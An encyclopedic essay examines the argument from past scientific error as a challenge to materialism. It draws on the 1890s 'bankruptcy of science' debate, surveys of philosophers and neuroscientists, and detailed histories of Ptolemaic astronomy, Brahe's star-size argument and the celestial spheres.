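# Overturned scientific theories and confidence in materialism

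## The argument from past error and what materialism claims

In the philosophy of science, the pessimistic induction, or argument from past error, is the argument that the failures of earlier theories are a reason to doubt present ones. Astronomers once agreed that the Earth stood still at the centre of the universe and that rigid spheres carried the planets around it. For centuries many scholars also believed that a chemical process could turn base metals into gold. Later scientists gave up these beliefs. Philosophers have mostly aimed the argument at theories in physics and chemistry, but critics of materialism can use it too. Materialism is the view that everything, including minds, is physical or depends wholly on the physical. Many scientists and philosophers hold it today, and a critic can ask why it should last when geocentrism did not.

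### The argument in three steps

A plain version of the argument runs as follows.

1. Many past theories were successful, and the experts of their day accepted them.
2. Later scientists found those theories to be false.
3. Present theories have the same kind of success and the same kind of backing, so they are probably false too, or at least their success is no sign that they are true.

Success here means empirical success, a theory's record of correct predictions, explanations and practical results. The backing is scientific consensus, which means that nearly all the experts in a field agree that a claim is established. There is no official threshold for "nearly all". Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues (2022) surveyed 166 consciousness researchers for *An academic survey on theoretical foundations* and required more than 75% of answers to be on one side, which still allows a sizeable minority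 to disagree.

The argument is stronger when it starts from theories that were successful than from theories that experts agreed on. Experts can agree out of habit, or because they would lose their jobs for dissenting, so it is not very surprising when such agreement proves mistaken. A false theory that kept yielding correct predictions is much harder to explain away. For this reason, Larry Laudan's well-known 1981 list consists of theories he considered both successful and false.

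The last step also assumes that the present is no exception to the pattern. The philosopher Mary Hesse called this the principle of no privilege in 1976. William Newton-Smith wrote in 1981 that, going by the record, we should expect any theory to prove false within about 200 years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* quotes both. An obvious reply is that the present may well be special. Physicians have far more evidence for modern physiology than their predecessors had for the four humours.

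### What "found to be false" covers

In the eighteenth century, chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. No such substance exists, and chemists discarded the theory entirely. Newton's mechanics is also false, strictly speaking, since Einstein's relativity gives more accurate results at very high speeds and in strong gravity. But at ordinary speeds the differences are tiny, and engineers still use Newton's equations.

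Atomic theory, by contrast, went from doubt to acceptance. Late in the nineteenth century, eminent scientists, including the French chemist Marcelin Berthelot, objected to the idea that matter consists of particles too small to see. Albert Einstein then explained Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny grains in a liquid, as the effect of molecules striking the grains, and Jean Perrin measured it. One sceptic after another accepted atoms in the first decade of the twentieth century.

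These cases should not carry the same weight. Phlogiston supports the pessimist because the theory had real successes but was wrong about what exists. If today's physics ends up like Newton's, there is much less to worry about. Atoms support the optimist because they are a lasting addition to knowledge, but the experts who had dismissed them were wrong, which is also a reason to be wary of confident denials. Dualists, who hold that mind is something over and above the physical, can take some comfort from that.

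### Scientific realism and the no-miracles argument

The pessimistic induction is an argument against scientific realism, the view that well-tested theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can observe, such as electrons. The main argument for realism is the no-miracles argument, named after the philosopher Hilary Putnam's remark that the success of science would be a miracle if theories were not at least roughly true. Newton-Smith argued similarly from the fact that newer theories predict better than older ones. He thought this improvement would be "totally mystifying" unless scientists were capturing more and more of the truth.

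Realists rely most on novel predictions, which are correct predictions of facts that nobody used to build the theory. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in Uranus's orbit to calculate where an unseen planet should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that position. Newton could not have adjusted his mechanics to fit a planet that no one knew about. Einstein later corrected the Newtonian mechanics behind the prediction, and corrections like this are why realists call successful theories only "approximately" true.

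The two arguments conflict over whether we can infer a theory's truth from its success. The inference fails if plainly false theories had the same kind of success. To defend it, a realist has to show either that those theories were less successful than they seem, or that the parts responsible for their success were true and survive in later theories.

### Materialism and dualism

Materialism goes back to ancient Greece, where Democritus reputedly taught that there is nothing but atoms and the void. The word "materialism" entered English in the late seventeenth century. "Physicalism" dates from the 1930s, when Otto Neurath and Rudolf Carnap, two members of the Vienna Circle of philosophers and scientists, used it for a thesis about language. Few philosophers now distinguish between the words, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) uses them interchangeably.

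Materialists, whose slogan is that everything is physical, accept that courts exist even though a court is not an object anyone could weigh. They hold that the facts about courts depend on physical facts. The philosopher David Lewis compared this dependence to a dot-matrix picture. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but these features are only patterns in the dots, so two pictures with exactly the same dots cannot differ in symmetry. Likewise, if materialism is true, an exact physical copy of our universe would be a copy in every other respect, including what people feel. Philosophers call this relation supervenience. Most now think that materialism requires something stronger, because a dualist could agree that physical facts necessitate mental facts and still insist that the mental facts are of a different nature.

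Dualism comes in two main forms. Substance dualists believe in non-physical things, such as souls. Property dualists accept that all things are physical, but hold that some, such as human beings, have mental properties distinct from all their physical properties. Evidence against souls therefore does not establish materialism.

### Two ways to turn the argument on materialism

One form of the argument concerns physics. Materialists rely on physics for their account of what the physical is, and physicists have changed that account before. In the eighteenth century, George Berkeley could describe matter as an inert, senseless substance with extension, shape and motion. Gravity does not fit that description, so anyone who has called themselves a materialist since Newton must mean something different from what Democritus meant. If physics changes again, materialists who tie their view to the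 present theory are probably committed to a falsehood, and those who tie it to some future theory cannot say what they believe. Philosophers call this problem Hempel's dilemma.

The other way is to predict that people will abandon materialism itself, as they abandoned geocentrism. On this version, our descendants will find it odd that anyone thought the mind depended wholly on matter.

Neither version establishes the other, though they are easily confused. Physicists might replace particles and fields with something nobody has yet imagined, and minds might depend just as completely on that. Physics might also stay exactly as it is while property dualism turned out to be true, provided that the extra mental properties did not affect how matter moves. The second version has a further difficulty. Past failures were mostly failures of particular theories, which scientists tested by calculation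 and experiment. Materialism is a general thesis about what exists and does not predict things like the positions of planets, so it is debatable whether it belongs in the same class as phlogiston.

### The "bankruptcy of science", 1889 to 1900

The first public quarrel over the argument from past error took place in Paris in 1889. The literary critic Ferdinand Brunetière, reviewing Paul Bourget's novel *Le Disciple*, wondered whether natural selection might soon be forgotten like Descartes's vortices, the whirlpools of matter once used to explain the planets' motions. An anonymous writer took up the question in the *Revue Scientifique* that August but offered more encouragement than argument, telling scientists to press on without looking back.

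Leo Tolstoy put the reasoning clearly in his 1893 essay "The Non-Acting". He wrote that we have no right to suppose that our own century is an exception and that, by analogy, some of what learned people now call science will one day look to our descendants as medieval scholasticism looks to us. Tolstoy was careful to say "some", and he gave no way of telling which parts would be discarded.

The word "bankruptcy" became prominent in January 1895, when Brunetière published "Après une visite au Vatican" in the *Revue des Deux Mondes*, the review he edited. He charged that science was at least partly bankrupt, but his complaint differed from Tolstoy's. According to the summary The Spectator printed on 26 January, he faulted science for breaking its promises, since it had not established the universal morality that Condorcet had expected of it or explained the origin of language or society. None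 of these failures involved a successful theory that later proved false. Brunetière went on to argue that morality needs religion, and he favoured Catholicism. The essay also reached readers outside the review. According to a letter in The Spectator, *M. Brunetiere on Science and Religion*, the *Journal des Débats* reprinted almost all of it and gave it a two-column leading article.

Twelve years later, in the preface to *Questions Actuelles*, Brunetière (1907) rejected the reading that science had gone bankrupt. He wrote that science was sovereign in its own domain, but that this domain would never include all human knowledge. This objection concerns the reach of science, and it would hold even if scientists had never abandoned a theory. A materialist could accept it, because the fact that some questions lie beyond scientific method does not show that anything exists beyond the physical.

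Charles Richet, a physiologist and the editor of the *Revue Scientifique*, had answered the 1895 essay within days. He listed practical achievements, from railways to the electric battery, and gave a historical example of misplaced pessimism. In 1823 Jean-Louis Prévost and Jean-Baptiste Dumas, having failed to isolate the colouring matter of blood, thought it almost certain that nobody ever would. Forty years later chemists had isolated and analysed the substance, haemoglobin. Richet concluded that we should never call a scientific question permanently unanswerable. His example is a good reply to Brunetière's list of unanswered questions but a weak one to Tolstoy, because scientists who keep finding answers may also keep replacing them.

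Richet also conceded in his defence that science deals only with phenomena, that the inner nature of things escapes us, and that scientists had never promised otherwise. Berthelot made the same argument in 1897. This position is safe, since descriptions of phenomena tend to outlast the theories that explain them. But materialists cannot use it, because materialism is a claim about the nature of everything, and Richet and Berthelot had denied that science provides that kind of knowledge.

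Henri Poincaré, the mathematician and physicist, tried to keep more of past theories. In an address to the International Congress of Physics in Paris in 1900, he described how outsiders see theories fall one after another, "ruins accumulated on ruins", and conclude that theorising is futile. He called their scepticism superficial, since the ruins may still be useful. He thought that the relations between things expressed in a theory's equations last, while the things themselves stay hidden. The Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann argued that if the historical record discredits hypotheses about atoms, it discredits the equations too, because physicists had relied on atomic assumptions in constructing them. He thought that some equations and some hypotheses might last for good, and he was right at least about atoms.

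### How many experts accept materialism

Materialism is a modest majority view among philosophers, not the consensus that the comparison with geocentrism suggests. In the 2020 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, 51.9% of the 1,733 respondents who answered the question accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind and 32.1% towards non-physicalism, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Most of the others gave another answer. Fewer than a quarter of the philosophers invited completed the survey, so the figures are approximate. Support for physicalism does seem stable, since in comparable departments it was 56.5% in 2009 and 57.4% in 2020.

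Scientific realism had much more support, at 72.4%, so many philosophers trust science about things nobody can observe but are not physicalists about the mind. The question about physicalism covered only the mind. Some 38% of respondents favoured Platonism, the view that abstract objects such as numbers exist. That view is hard to reconcile with the claim that everything is physical, so support for materialism in the full sense may be lower than 52%.

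There is less evidence about scientists. *Eminent scientists reject the supernatural*, a survey of Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, included a question on whether consciousness survives death. Of those who answered, 99 of 121 biologists and 71 of 113 physical scientists strongly disagreed that it does. But a property dualist could disagree just as strongly, so the question measures disbelief in an afterlife better than it measures materialism.

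Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues (2026) asked about this more directly in *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience*. They wrote to about 280,000 researchers in 2025 and analysed answers from 2,657 neuroscientists. Of these, 63.6% agreed that all mental activity is reducible to the functioning of the brain. But 36.7% agreed that a human being consists of two interacting realities, one physical and one mental, which is close to a textbook statement of dualism. Respondents rated each statement separately, and the two figures add up to slightly more than 100%, so at least a few people must have agreed with both. The response rate was only 1.39%, and the subject may have attracted people who already cared about it, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for the whole field.

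The same neuroscientists also judged how common each view was among their colleagues, and 74.4% thought the reductive view was frequent or very frequent. Materialism therefore looks more like a consensus to people in the field than their own answers support. The share who hold it is below even the 75% that Francken and colleagues required for a consensus. Anyone who compares materialism with geocentrism is comparing a majority opinion with a doctrine that nearly every astronomer once accepted, and will need to argue more from materialism's successes than from the number of its adherents.

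## The Earth at the centre of the universe

From the second century AD until Kepler's time, astronomers relied on the *Almagest*, a treatise by Claudius Ptolemy of Alexandria, to predict where Mars would be on a given night. In Ptolemy's system the Earth stands still and everything else goes round it. The system is wrong, but its predictions were good, and around 1600 well-informed astronomers had respectable scientific reasons to believe the Earth was at rest. The pessimist can cite both the good predictions and these reasons.

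### How Ptolemy's model produces loops

Mars usually drifts eastward against the background stars. About every 26 months it slows down, stops, moves westward for a couple of months and then turns east again, so its path forms a loop. The loops differ in width and are unevenly spaced around the sky. Greek astronomers worked out an explanation in stages, which Díez, Recio and Carman (2022) describe in *Does Explaining Past Success Require (Enough) Retention?*

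By about the third century BC, Greek astronomers had thought of placing a planet on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels along a large circle, the deferent, with the Earth in the middle. For Mars, the centre of the epicycle takes 1.88 years to go round the deferent, while Mars goes round the epicycle once a year. The two motions add up on the outer side of the epicycle and oppose each other on the inner side. The epicycle is about two-thirds as wide as the deferent, so the backward and forward speeds on the inner side are in the ratio of 0.66 to 0.53 (1 divided by 1.88). The backward motion is faster there, so Mars appears to reverse.

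If the Earth were exactly at the centre of the deferent, all the loops would look alike. Astronomers therefore moved the centre of the deferent away from the Earth, which made the circle eccentric. Loops on the nearer side then looked larger and further apart. This gave the right times and places for the loops but the wrong widths.

Ptolemy solved the remaining problem with the equant. This is a point on the far side of the deferent's centre from the Earth, and at the same distance from it. Someone standing at the equant would see the centre of the epicycle move through equal angles in equal times, which means that it really speeds up on the side nearer the Earth and slows down on the other. The change removed errors of several degrees, many times the width of the Moon. Kepler's improvement in 1609 was small by comparison. By his own account it came to 8 arcminutes as seen from the Sun, or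 about a quarter of the Moon's width. (An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree.)

Ptolemy believed that his circles existed in the heavens and were more than a convenient way to calculate. Many later scholars thought that solid spheres carried these circles round.

### A prediction about the brightness of Mars

Ptolemy adjusted his model to fit recorded positions of Mars, so it is not very surprising that the model gave good positions. Realists ask for novel predictions, and Carman and Díez (2015) argued in *Did Ptolemy make novel predictions?* that he made several, using hypotheses that later astronomers gave up.

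One of them concerns the brightness of Mars. Mars would make loops whichever way it went round its epicycle, on the near side in one direction and on the far side in the other. Ptolemy chose the direction by looking at how the planet's speed changes during a loop. His choice puts Mars closest to the Earth in the middle of the loop, when it is opposite the Sun in the sky, so it should be brightest then, and it is. Carman and Díez found that the historical records support the view that Ptolemy did not use this fact to build the model.

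The deferent is eccentric, so the model also implies that Mars comes closer during some loops than during others. The resulting differences in brightness are easy to see without a telescope. Mars is more than four times as bright at its closest approaches as at its most distant ones. Díez and colleagues mistakenly think the differences are too small to see with the naked eye, and conclude that Ptolemy certainly did not use them. The claim of novelty therefore has to depend on the historical records and not on what was visible.

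Ptolemy's distances were much less accurate in other cases. His model brings the Moon nearly twice as close at some times as at others, so the Moon should sometimes look almost twice as wide, which it never does. Copernicus later objected to this. Anyone who counts only the success with Mars will overestimate how well the theory predicted distances.

### Why astronomers rejected a moving Earth

In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus proposed that the Earth turns on its axis every day and goes round the Sun every year. In his system, Mars sometimes appears to move backwards because the Earth overtakes it. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, the best observer of the century, admired the mathematics but thought the Earth a "hulking, lazy body, unfit for motion". In Tycho's system, the planets circle the Sun, and the Sun circles a stationary Earth. Both systems give the Sun, Moon and planets the same relative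 positions, so astronomers could not choose between them by observing how these bodies move. They had to look for differences among the stars or on the Earth itself.

If the Earth moves round the Sun, the stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, as trees do when you walk past them. This shift is called parallax, and nobody could find it. Copernicus answered that the stars are too far away for us to notice it.

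The daily rotation ought to be detectable too. Galileo argued in 1632 that it is not, because everything on the Earth shares the Earth's motion. Passengers in the cabin of a smoothly sailing ship cannot tell from dripping water or flying insects whether the ship is moving. But the Earth turns rather than moving straight ahead like the ship. The top of a tower is further from the Earth's axis than the bottom and moves east slightly faster, so a ball dropped from the top should land slightly east of the point directly below. A cannonball fired northward should also drift east, because the ground further north moves more slowly.

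The Italian Jesuit Giovanni Battista Riccioli argued against the Earth's rotation on the grounds that it would deflect falling balls and cannonballs, and that no one had observed either effect. He believed that the best gunners could put a shot into the muzzle of an enemy's cannon and would have noticed any drift. *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth* (Graney, 2011) explains that both effects are real, and that physicists now call the cannonball's drift the Coriolis effect. Isaac Newton suggested the falling-ball test to Robert Hooke in 1679 and thought a drop of 20 or 30 yards might be enough. Hooke tried it without success. At the latitude of London, a ball falling that far lands only one or two millimetres to the east. Riccioli was right that a turning Earth would deflect the ball, but he and his contemporaries did not know how hard the deflection would be to measure.

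### Brahe's argument from the size of the stars

Brahe's other argument needed no theory of motion at all. Suppose that a star's parallax is the angle by which it shifts when we move sideways by one Earth–Sun distance. This is also how wide the Earth–Sun distance would look from the star. We can compare that angle with how wide the star looks to us, and because the distance between us and the star is the same in both cases, it cancels out:

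star's diameter (in Earth–Sun distances) = apparent width ÷ parallax

According to Graney (2018), in *Of Mites and Men*, Brahe measured the brightest stars at a little under 3 arcminutes, about a tenth of the Moon's width. If a star is 3 arcminutes wide and its parallax is below 1 arcminute, since a larger one would have been noticeable, it must be more than 3 Earth–Sun distances across, while the Earth's whole orbit is only 2 across. The Sun's diameter is slightly less than a hundredth of the Earth–Sun distance, so the star would be more than 300 times as wide as the Sun. Even the faintest visible stars, which Brahe put at 20 arcseconds (a third of an arcminute), would be more than 30 times as wide as the Sun. In Brahe's own system the stars have no parallax, so they can lie just beyond Saturn, which makes them similar in size to the planets.

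Johannes Kepler replied in 1606, in a book about a new star that had appeared two years earlier. He accepted that the stars were giants. By his own estimate of their distance, a star that appeared 3 arcminutes wide was as large as Saturn's orbit. But he found it harder to believe that the Earth did not turn, because the heavens would then have to circle it every day, and Saturn would have to travel more than two million German miles an hour instead of 300. He calculated that this was about 7,500 times as fast, but he had confused a radius with a diameter and should have got twice that figure. He also argued that sizes in nature vary enormously and that nothing is too large for God to create.

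Riccioli was not persuaded. He said that whether the Earth or the heavens turn, the rotation takes one day, so the speed is the same in proportion to size. Nobody could refute the appeal to God's power, he thought, but it would not satisfy the prudent. The same appeal would also excuse the enormous speeds that Kepler objected to.

Stars look much smaller through a telescope, but they would still have to be enormous if Copernicus was right. Galileo put the brightest at no more than 5 arcseconds. He assumed that a faint star was as large as the Sun and calculated that it would be 2,160 times as far away. But a star at that distance would have a parallax of about 1.6 arcminutes, which astronomers would have noticed. *Riccioli Measures the Stars* (Graney, 2010) describes how Riccioli's team estimated the widths of stars by comparing them with drawings of Jupiter, and found 18 arcseconds for Sirius.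 On Copernican assumptions, and especially when Riccioli worked from the absence of parallax, the stars would be thousands or tens of thousands of times as wide as the Earth. With the Earth at rest, they would be between a seventh of the Earth's width and 18 times its width.

### Riccioli's verdict of 1651

Riccioli put all this into his *Almagestum Novum*, an astronomy book of some 1,500 pages, along with 126 arguments about the Earth's motion, 49 for and 77 against. He rejected most of the arguments on both sides, some because he thought they were silly, and based his verdict on a few that he believed the Copernicans could not answer, mainly those about the sizes of the stars and the missing effects of rotation. He concluded in favour of a system like Brahe's. Several later writers suggested that he had decided by counting the arguments, but Graney shows that he had not.

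It is hard to say how free Riccioli was to conclude otherwise. He was a Jesuit priest, and in 1616 the Roman Inquisition's consultants had called the motion of the Earth absurd in philosophy and contrary to Scripture. In *Francesco Ingoli's Essay to Galileo*, Graney (2012) argues that science was part of the reason for the condemnation, since the essay on which the consultants probably relied drew largely on Brahe. Other historians give more weight to religion. J. L. Heilbron holds that Riccioli's opposition rested ultimately on faith. Agreement among Catholic astronomers after 1616 is therefore poor evidence of what they would have thought without pressure from Rome. That pressure cannot explain the opinion of Brahe, a Lutheran who died in 1601, although he too was pleased that his system did not offend Scripture.

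Many historians and philosophers now think that the first Copernicans were lucky. Every important fact about the heavens known in 1600 was compatible with a stationary Earth, so on this view Kepler and Galileo were right without adequate evidence. Vincenzo Crupi disagrees in a chapter of *Proofs and Research Programmes* (2025), edited by Frigg, Alexander and colleagues. He defends the argument, made by the philosophers Imre Lakatos and Elie Zahar in 1975, that known facts supported Copernicus's theory in a way that they did not support its rivals. For example, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn all appear to loop backwards when they are opposite the Sun. Ptolemy had to build this into the model of each planet separately, but it follows necessarily if the loops come from the Earth's own motion. This is a good reason to prefer Copernicus to Ptolemy, but a weaker reason to prefer him to Brahe, whose planets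 also circle the Sun and whose system gives the same result.

If the Copernicans were lucky, careful astronomers in 1600 followed the evidence and still ended up with a false theory. This kind of error should worry us more than one caused by dogma, because modern scientists cannot avoid it just by being open-minded.

### What changed astronomers' minds

Astronomers rejected Ptolemy's system first. In 1610 Galileo saw by telescope that Venus has phases like the Moon's, from a thin crescent to nearly full. In Ptolemy's system Venus always stays between us and the Sun, so we could never see it nearly full. The phases show that Venus circles the Sun, as it does in both Copernicus's and Brahe's systems. Riccioli therefore compared those two and gave Ptolemy's little attention.

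Kepler had meanwhile given up circular orbits, and in 1609 he announced that Mars moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and moves faster when it is closer to the Sun. When applied to all the planets, including the Earth, these rules gave better predictions than any earlier system. They made the Earth look like an ordinary planet, but they did not strictly exclude a stationary Earth, because an astronomer can describe the same relative motions with the Earth at rest.

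Newton's *Principia* (1687) then explained the ellipses by deriving Kepler's laws from a force of gravity that also accounts for the tides and the fall of a stone, though the nature of gravity remained a puzzle. If gravity works as Newton said, a very massive Sun cannot orbit a small Earth. Brahe's system has no comparable physics behind it.

In 1728 the English astronomer James Bradley provided the first direct evidence that the Earth goes round the Sun. While looking for parallax, he found a different effect, in which near and distant stars shift equally, by up to about 20 arcseconds either way over the year. He realised that the Earth's own speed causes this effect, called the aberration of light. A telescope on a moving Earth has to lean slightly forward to catch starlight, as someone running through vertical rain has to tilt an umbrella. In 1757 Pietro Lazzari, a Jesuit who advised the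 Inquisition, cited Bradley and Newton when he recommended lifting the prohibitions on Copernican books. He maintained, and Graney largely agrees, that the evidence in 1616 had been against Copernicus.

The argument from star sizes took longer to answer completely. In the 1630s the English astronomer Jeremiah Horrocks observed that stars vanish instantly when the Moon passes in front of them, whereas something with a visible width should fade gradually. His observations were not published until about ten years after Riccioli's book. In 1835 George Airy gave the full explanation. Light spreads out as it passes through the round opening of a telescope, so even a point of light looks like a small disk, and the disks Riccioli had measured were produced by his telescope in this way.

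In 1838, Friedrich Bessel finally measured parallax for a star, the faint 61 Cygni. It was about a third of an arcsecond, far too small for Brahe or Riccioli to have seen. Brahe's geometry was correct, but the apparent widths he used for the stars were wrong. With modern figures, his formula gives a sensible answer. The brighter of the two stars that make up 61 Cygni has an apparent width of about 0.0018 arcseconds and a parallax of 0.286 arcseconds. Dividing the width by the parallax gives an actual width of 0.006 Earth–Sun distances, or two-thirds of the Sun's width.

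By 1838 almost all astronomers accepted that the Earth moves, most of them because of Newton's physics. The observations of Bradley and Bessel confirmed it by methods largely independent of the original arguments. Nobody seriously expects a reversal, and even the pessimist cannot, because geocentrism counts as an error only if the Earth does move.

### What Kepler kept from Ptolemy

Selective realists believe only those parts of a theory that produced its successes, and they expect later theories to keep these parts. Díez and colleagues tested this on Mars. They started from Kepler's theory and changed it step by step into Ptolemy's:

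1. Kepler's Mars moves so that a line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Replace this rule with an equant at the other focus of the ellipse, where there is nothing.
2. Replace the ellipse with a circle.
3. Do the same for the Earth's orbit.
4. Hold the Earth still and let the Sun go round it, carrying Mars's orbit along, much as in Brahe's system.
5. Swap the two circles, so that Mars travels on a copy of the Sun's orbit, which becomes the epicycle, and the centre of this copy travels on a circle the size of Mars's orbit, which becomes the deferent.
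6. Simplify the epicycle as Ptolemy did, by treating its centre as the point around which Mars moves uniformly.

The fourth and fifth steps make no difference at all to where we should see Mars. The others make only a small difference, partly because the ellipse is so nearly a circle. It is less than half a per cent narrower than it is long. The derivation therefore explains why Ptolemy did so well and also how large his errors were. Several quantities carry over from one theory to the other, at least approximately:

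| In Kepler's theory | In Ptolemy's model |
|---|---|
| Time Mars takes to go round the Sun (1.88 years) | Time the epicycle's centre takes to go round the deferent |
| Time the Earth takes to go round the Sun (1 year) | Time Mars takes to go round the epicycle |
| Size of the Earth's orbit relative to Mars's (about 2 to 3) | Size of the epicycle relative to the deferent |
| Distance from the Sun to the centre of Mars's orbit | Distance from the Earth to the centre of the deferent, in proportion |
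| The empty focus of Mars's ellipse | The equant |

Díez and colleagues think that most of this agreement is only between numbers. For example, the period of one year belongs to Mars in Ptolemy's theory and to the Earth in Kepler's. They accept that a few items survived, such as the average speed of Mars along its main circle, but these are not enough to derive the planet's positions. They also don't think Kepler kept the structure of Ptolemy's theory, since both the equations and the relations between the bodies changed. They add that being able to translate one theory into another proves very little. An astronomer can reproduce any closed path with enough circles, so an invented theory in which a long series of circular forces drives the planets would also translate into Kepler's.

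A realist can reply that Díez and colleagues are asking for too much of Ptolemy's theory to survive. Alai (2021), in *The Historical Challenge to Realism and Essential Deployment*, argues that a successful prediction supports only the weakest part of a hypothesis that is enough to produce it. If Newton had said that a demigod inside each body pulls on the others according to the law of gravity, we could drop the demigods and lose none of the predictions. We can likewise leave out Ptolemy's claims about which body is at rest and what circles what. We are left with the claim that the line from the Earth to Mars is the sum of two lines, with lengths in a ratio of roughly 3 to 2. The longer line turns once every 1.88 years and the shorter once a year. This is enough to produce the loops and to make Mars closest and brightest in the middle of them. Kepler's theory contains the same claim, with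 corrections.

Díez and colleagues anticipated a similar argument. They object that the relative positions of the Earth and Mars follow from what we observe, so any later theory that fits the observations must keep them, and the realist has predicted nothing. This is true of Mars's direction but not of its distance, which Ptolemy had no means of measuring. Elsewhere in the paper, they grant that a different and more complicated arrangement in space could fit the same observations. Ptolemy's claim about the changing distance therefore went beyond his evidence, and later theories have kept it.

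So the realist has a reasonable answer, but it would have been little help to an astronomer of Ptolemy's time. Alai admits that scientists often cannot tell in advance which parts of a theory are dispensable. Astronomers would have been most confident that the Earth stands still, but what survived was an abstract claim about two turning lines, which nobody had thought to separate from the rest of the theory.

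## The crystal spheres that carried the planets

An astronomer who knows how Ptolemy's two lines turn can work out where to look for Mars, but not what makes it move. From Aristotle's time until the 1580s, the usual explanation was that transparent, rotating spheres carried the planets round the Earth. No such spheres exist. The theory comes first on Laudan's list of successful theories that turned out to be false, so it matters how much the spheres contributed to its success.

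### From geometry to machinery

The Greek mathematician Eudoxus introduced the spheres in the fourth century BC. In his scheme, each planet sits on the innermost of four spheres, all centred on the Earth. Each sphere turns steadily on an axis fixed in the next one out, so the planet's path combines all four motions. The outermost sphere turns once a day with the stars, and the second takes the planet slowly round the zodiac. The inner two turn in opposite directions on slightly different axes, which swings the planet back and forth and sometimes makes it appear to reverse. The Sun and Moon never reverse and have only three spheres each. According to Swinburne University, the scheme was adequate for Jupiter and Saturn but poor for Mars and Venus. It also did not explain why the planets change in brightness, because it kept each one at a fixed distance from the Earth.

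Kelly (1964), in *Celestial Motors*, thinks that Eudoxus regarded the spheres only as a mathematical device. Aristotle, in *Metaphysics*, treated them as real bodies in a single connected mechanism. This created a difficulty, since Saturn's spheres would pass their motions on to Jupiter's, and so on down to the Moon. He therefore placed extra spheres between the sets to cancel the unwanted motions, always one fewer than in the set above. The count goes as follows:

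- Saturn and Jupiter have four spheres each. Mars, Venus, Mercury, the Sun and the Moon have five each, following improvements by the astronomer Callippus. That makes 33.
- Saturn and Jupiter need three cancelling spheres each, and the next four bodies need four each. The Moon needs none because nothing lies below it. That makes 22, and 55 in all.

Aristotle also gave a total of 47 spheres for anyone who left out Callippus's additions for the Sun and Moon, although his own rule gives 49. He reasoned that an eternal motion needs an eternal cause, so there were probably as many unmoved movers as spheres. These movers were immaterial beings that cause motion without moving. He left proof of the number to "more powerful thinkers".

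Some of the 55 spheres are mathematically unnecessary. The cancelling spheres leave the daily rotation in place, so the next planet down does not need its own sphere for that motion, yet Aristotle provided one. Beere (2003), in *Counting the Unmoved Movers*, argues that he wanted a proper cause for each planet's daily motion. Aristotle never specified the tilts or speeds of the spheres, and Kelly notes that calculations with the 55 would not have worked anyway. The spheres were meant to explain the motions, and astronomers had to get their predictions elsewhere.

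### How nested shells gave the size of the universe

Ptolemy's circles do not all have the same centre, so in the *Planetary Hypotheses*, written after the *Almagest*, he gave each planet a thick shell centred on the Earth. The shell contains an off-centre ring, and the epicycle is a small sphere that travels round inside the ring. The shell is just thick enough to hold the planet at its nearest to and farthest from the Earth.

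Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 15* (2025) lists the three assumptions Ptolemy made when he used these shells to calculate distances. He assumed that the bodies come in the order Moon, Mercury, Venus, Sun, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, that the *Almagest* gives the correct ratio of least to greatest distance for each, and that the shells fit together without gaps, so that one planet's greatest distance is the next one's least.

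The *Almagest* gives the planets' distances only as ratios. But Ptolemy had measured the Moon's distance, which was at most 64 Earth radii. Mercury's least distance must then also be 64. Its greatest distance is 88/34 times that, or 166, which is where Venus's sphere begins.

| Body | Ratio of least to greatest | Least distance (Earth radii) | Greatest distance (Earth radii) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 34 to 88 | 64 | 166 |
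| Venus | 16 to 104 | 166 | 1,079 |
| Sun | found separately | 1,160 | 1,260 |
| Mars | 1 to 7 | 1,260 | 8,820 |
| Jupiter | 23 to 37 | 8,820 | 14,187 |
| Saturn | 5 to 7 | 14,187 | 19,865 |

Ptolemy put the fixed stars just beyond Saturn, at about 20,000 Earth radii. (His arithmetic is very slightly off for Jupiter and Saturn.) Medieval scholars took such distances literally, and in the thirteenth century Roger Bacon worked out how long it would take to walk to the Moon.

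Ptolemy could check the shells against the Sun's distance, which he had calculated separately from eclipses. The result left a gap of only 7% between Venus and the Sun, and he thought a small change to the Moon's distance would close it. The close fit was a coincidence, though it must have looked like good evidence for the shells. The Sun is really about 23,500 Earth radii away, so Ptolemy's entire universe would fit inside the Earth's orbit.

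The table's ratios of farthest to nearest distance, however, are close to the modern values. Ptolemy's ratio for Mars was 7, and the modern figure is about 7.2. For Jupiter, both are about 1.6. He derived these ratios from his circles. The mistaken rule that there are no gaps came from the spheres.

Ptolemy was cautious about the physical side of his theory. According to *Ptolemy's Cosmology in Greek and Arabic* (Hullmeine, 2024), he held that only mathematics gives certain knowledge and that physics is conjecture. He considered replacing whole spheres with "sawn-off pieces" of them. He also compared each planetary system to a bird, with the planet as the heart that starts the movement and the spheres as the limbs that carry it out.

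### What "solid" and "crystalline" meant

*Celestial Physics*, by Omodeo and Regier, reports wide agreement that the spheres existed, though mathematical astronomers mostly left it to philosophers and theologians to explain how they turned. The arrangement of the spheres was more controversial. In the twelfth century the Andalusian philosopher Averroës urged astronomers to drop Ptolemy's off-centre spheres and go back to Aristotle's. Copernicus kept the spheres too, according to *Copernicus, the orbs, and the equant* (Barker, 1990). Barker argues that Copernicus's objection to Ptolemy's equant only makes sense if the spheres are real. A real sphere can turn steadily about its own centre, but not about some other point.

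The historian Edward Grant found that most medieval philosophers thought of these spheres as continuous bodies but did not think they were hard. Popular histories often describe them as hard, like glass. Medieval writers called the spheres solid, but the word could mean three-dimensional or filled in. An ancient account in *From Aristarchus to Diophantus* contrasts "solid" spheres with "hollow" ones. Edward Rosen, in *The dissolution of the solid celestial spheres* (1985), drew attention to Ibn al-Haytham, who had denied in the eleventh century that the spheres consist of solid matter.

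The word "crystalline" is even more misleading. Goldstein and Barker (1995), in *The role of Rothmann in the dissolution of the celestial spheres*, searched many early sources for planetary spheres of hard crystal and found only one possible example, a passage by Maimonides in which the comparison is about the spheres' transparency. The earliest text they found that presents hard crystal as the usual view before Brahe is a 1687 work by the French writer Bernard de Fontenelle.

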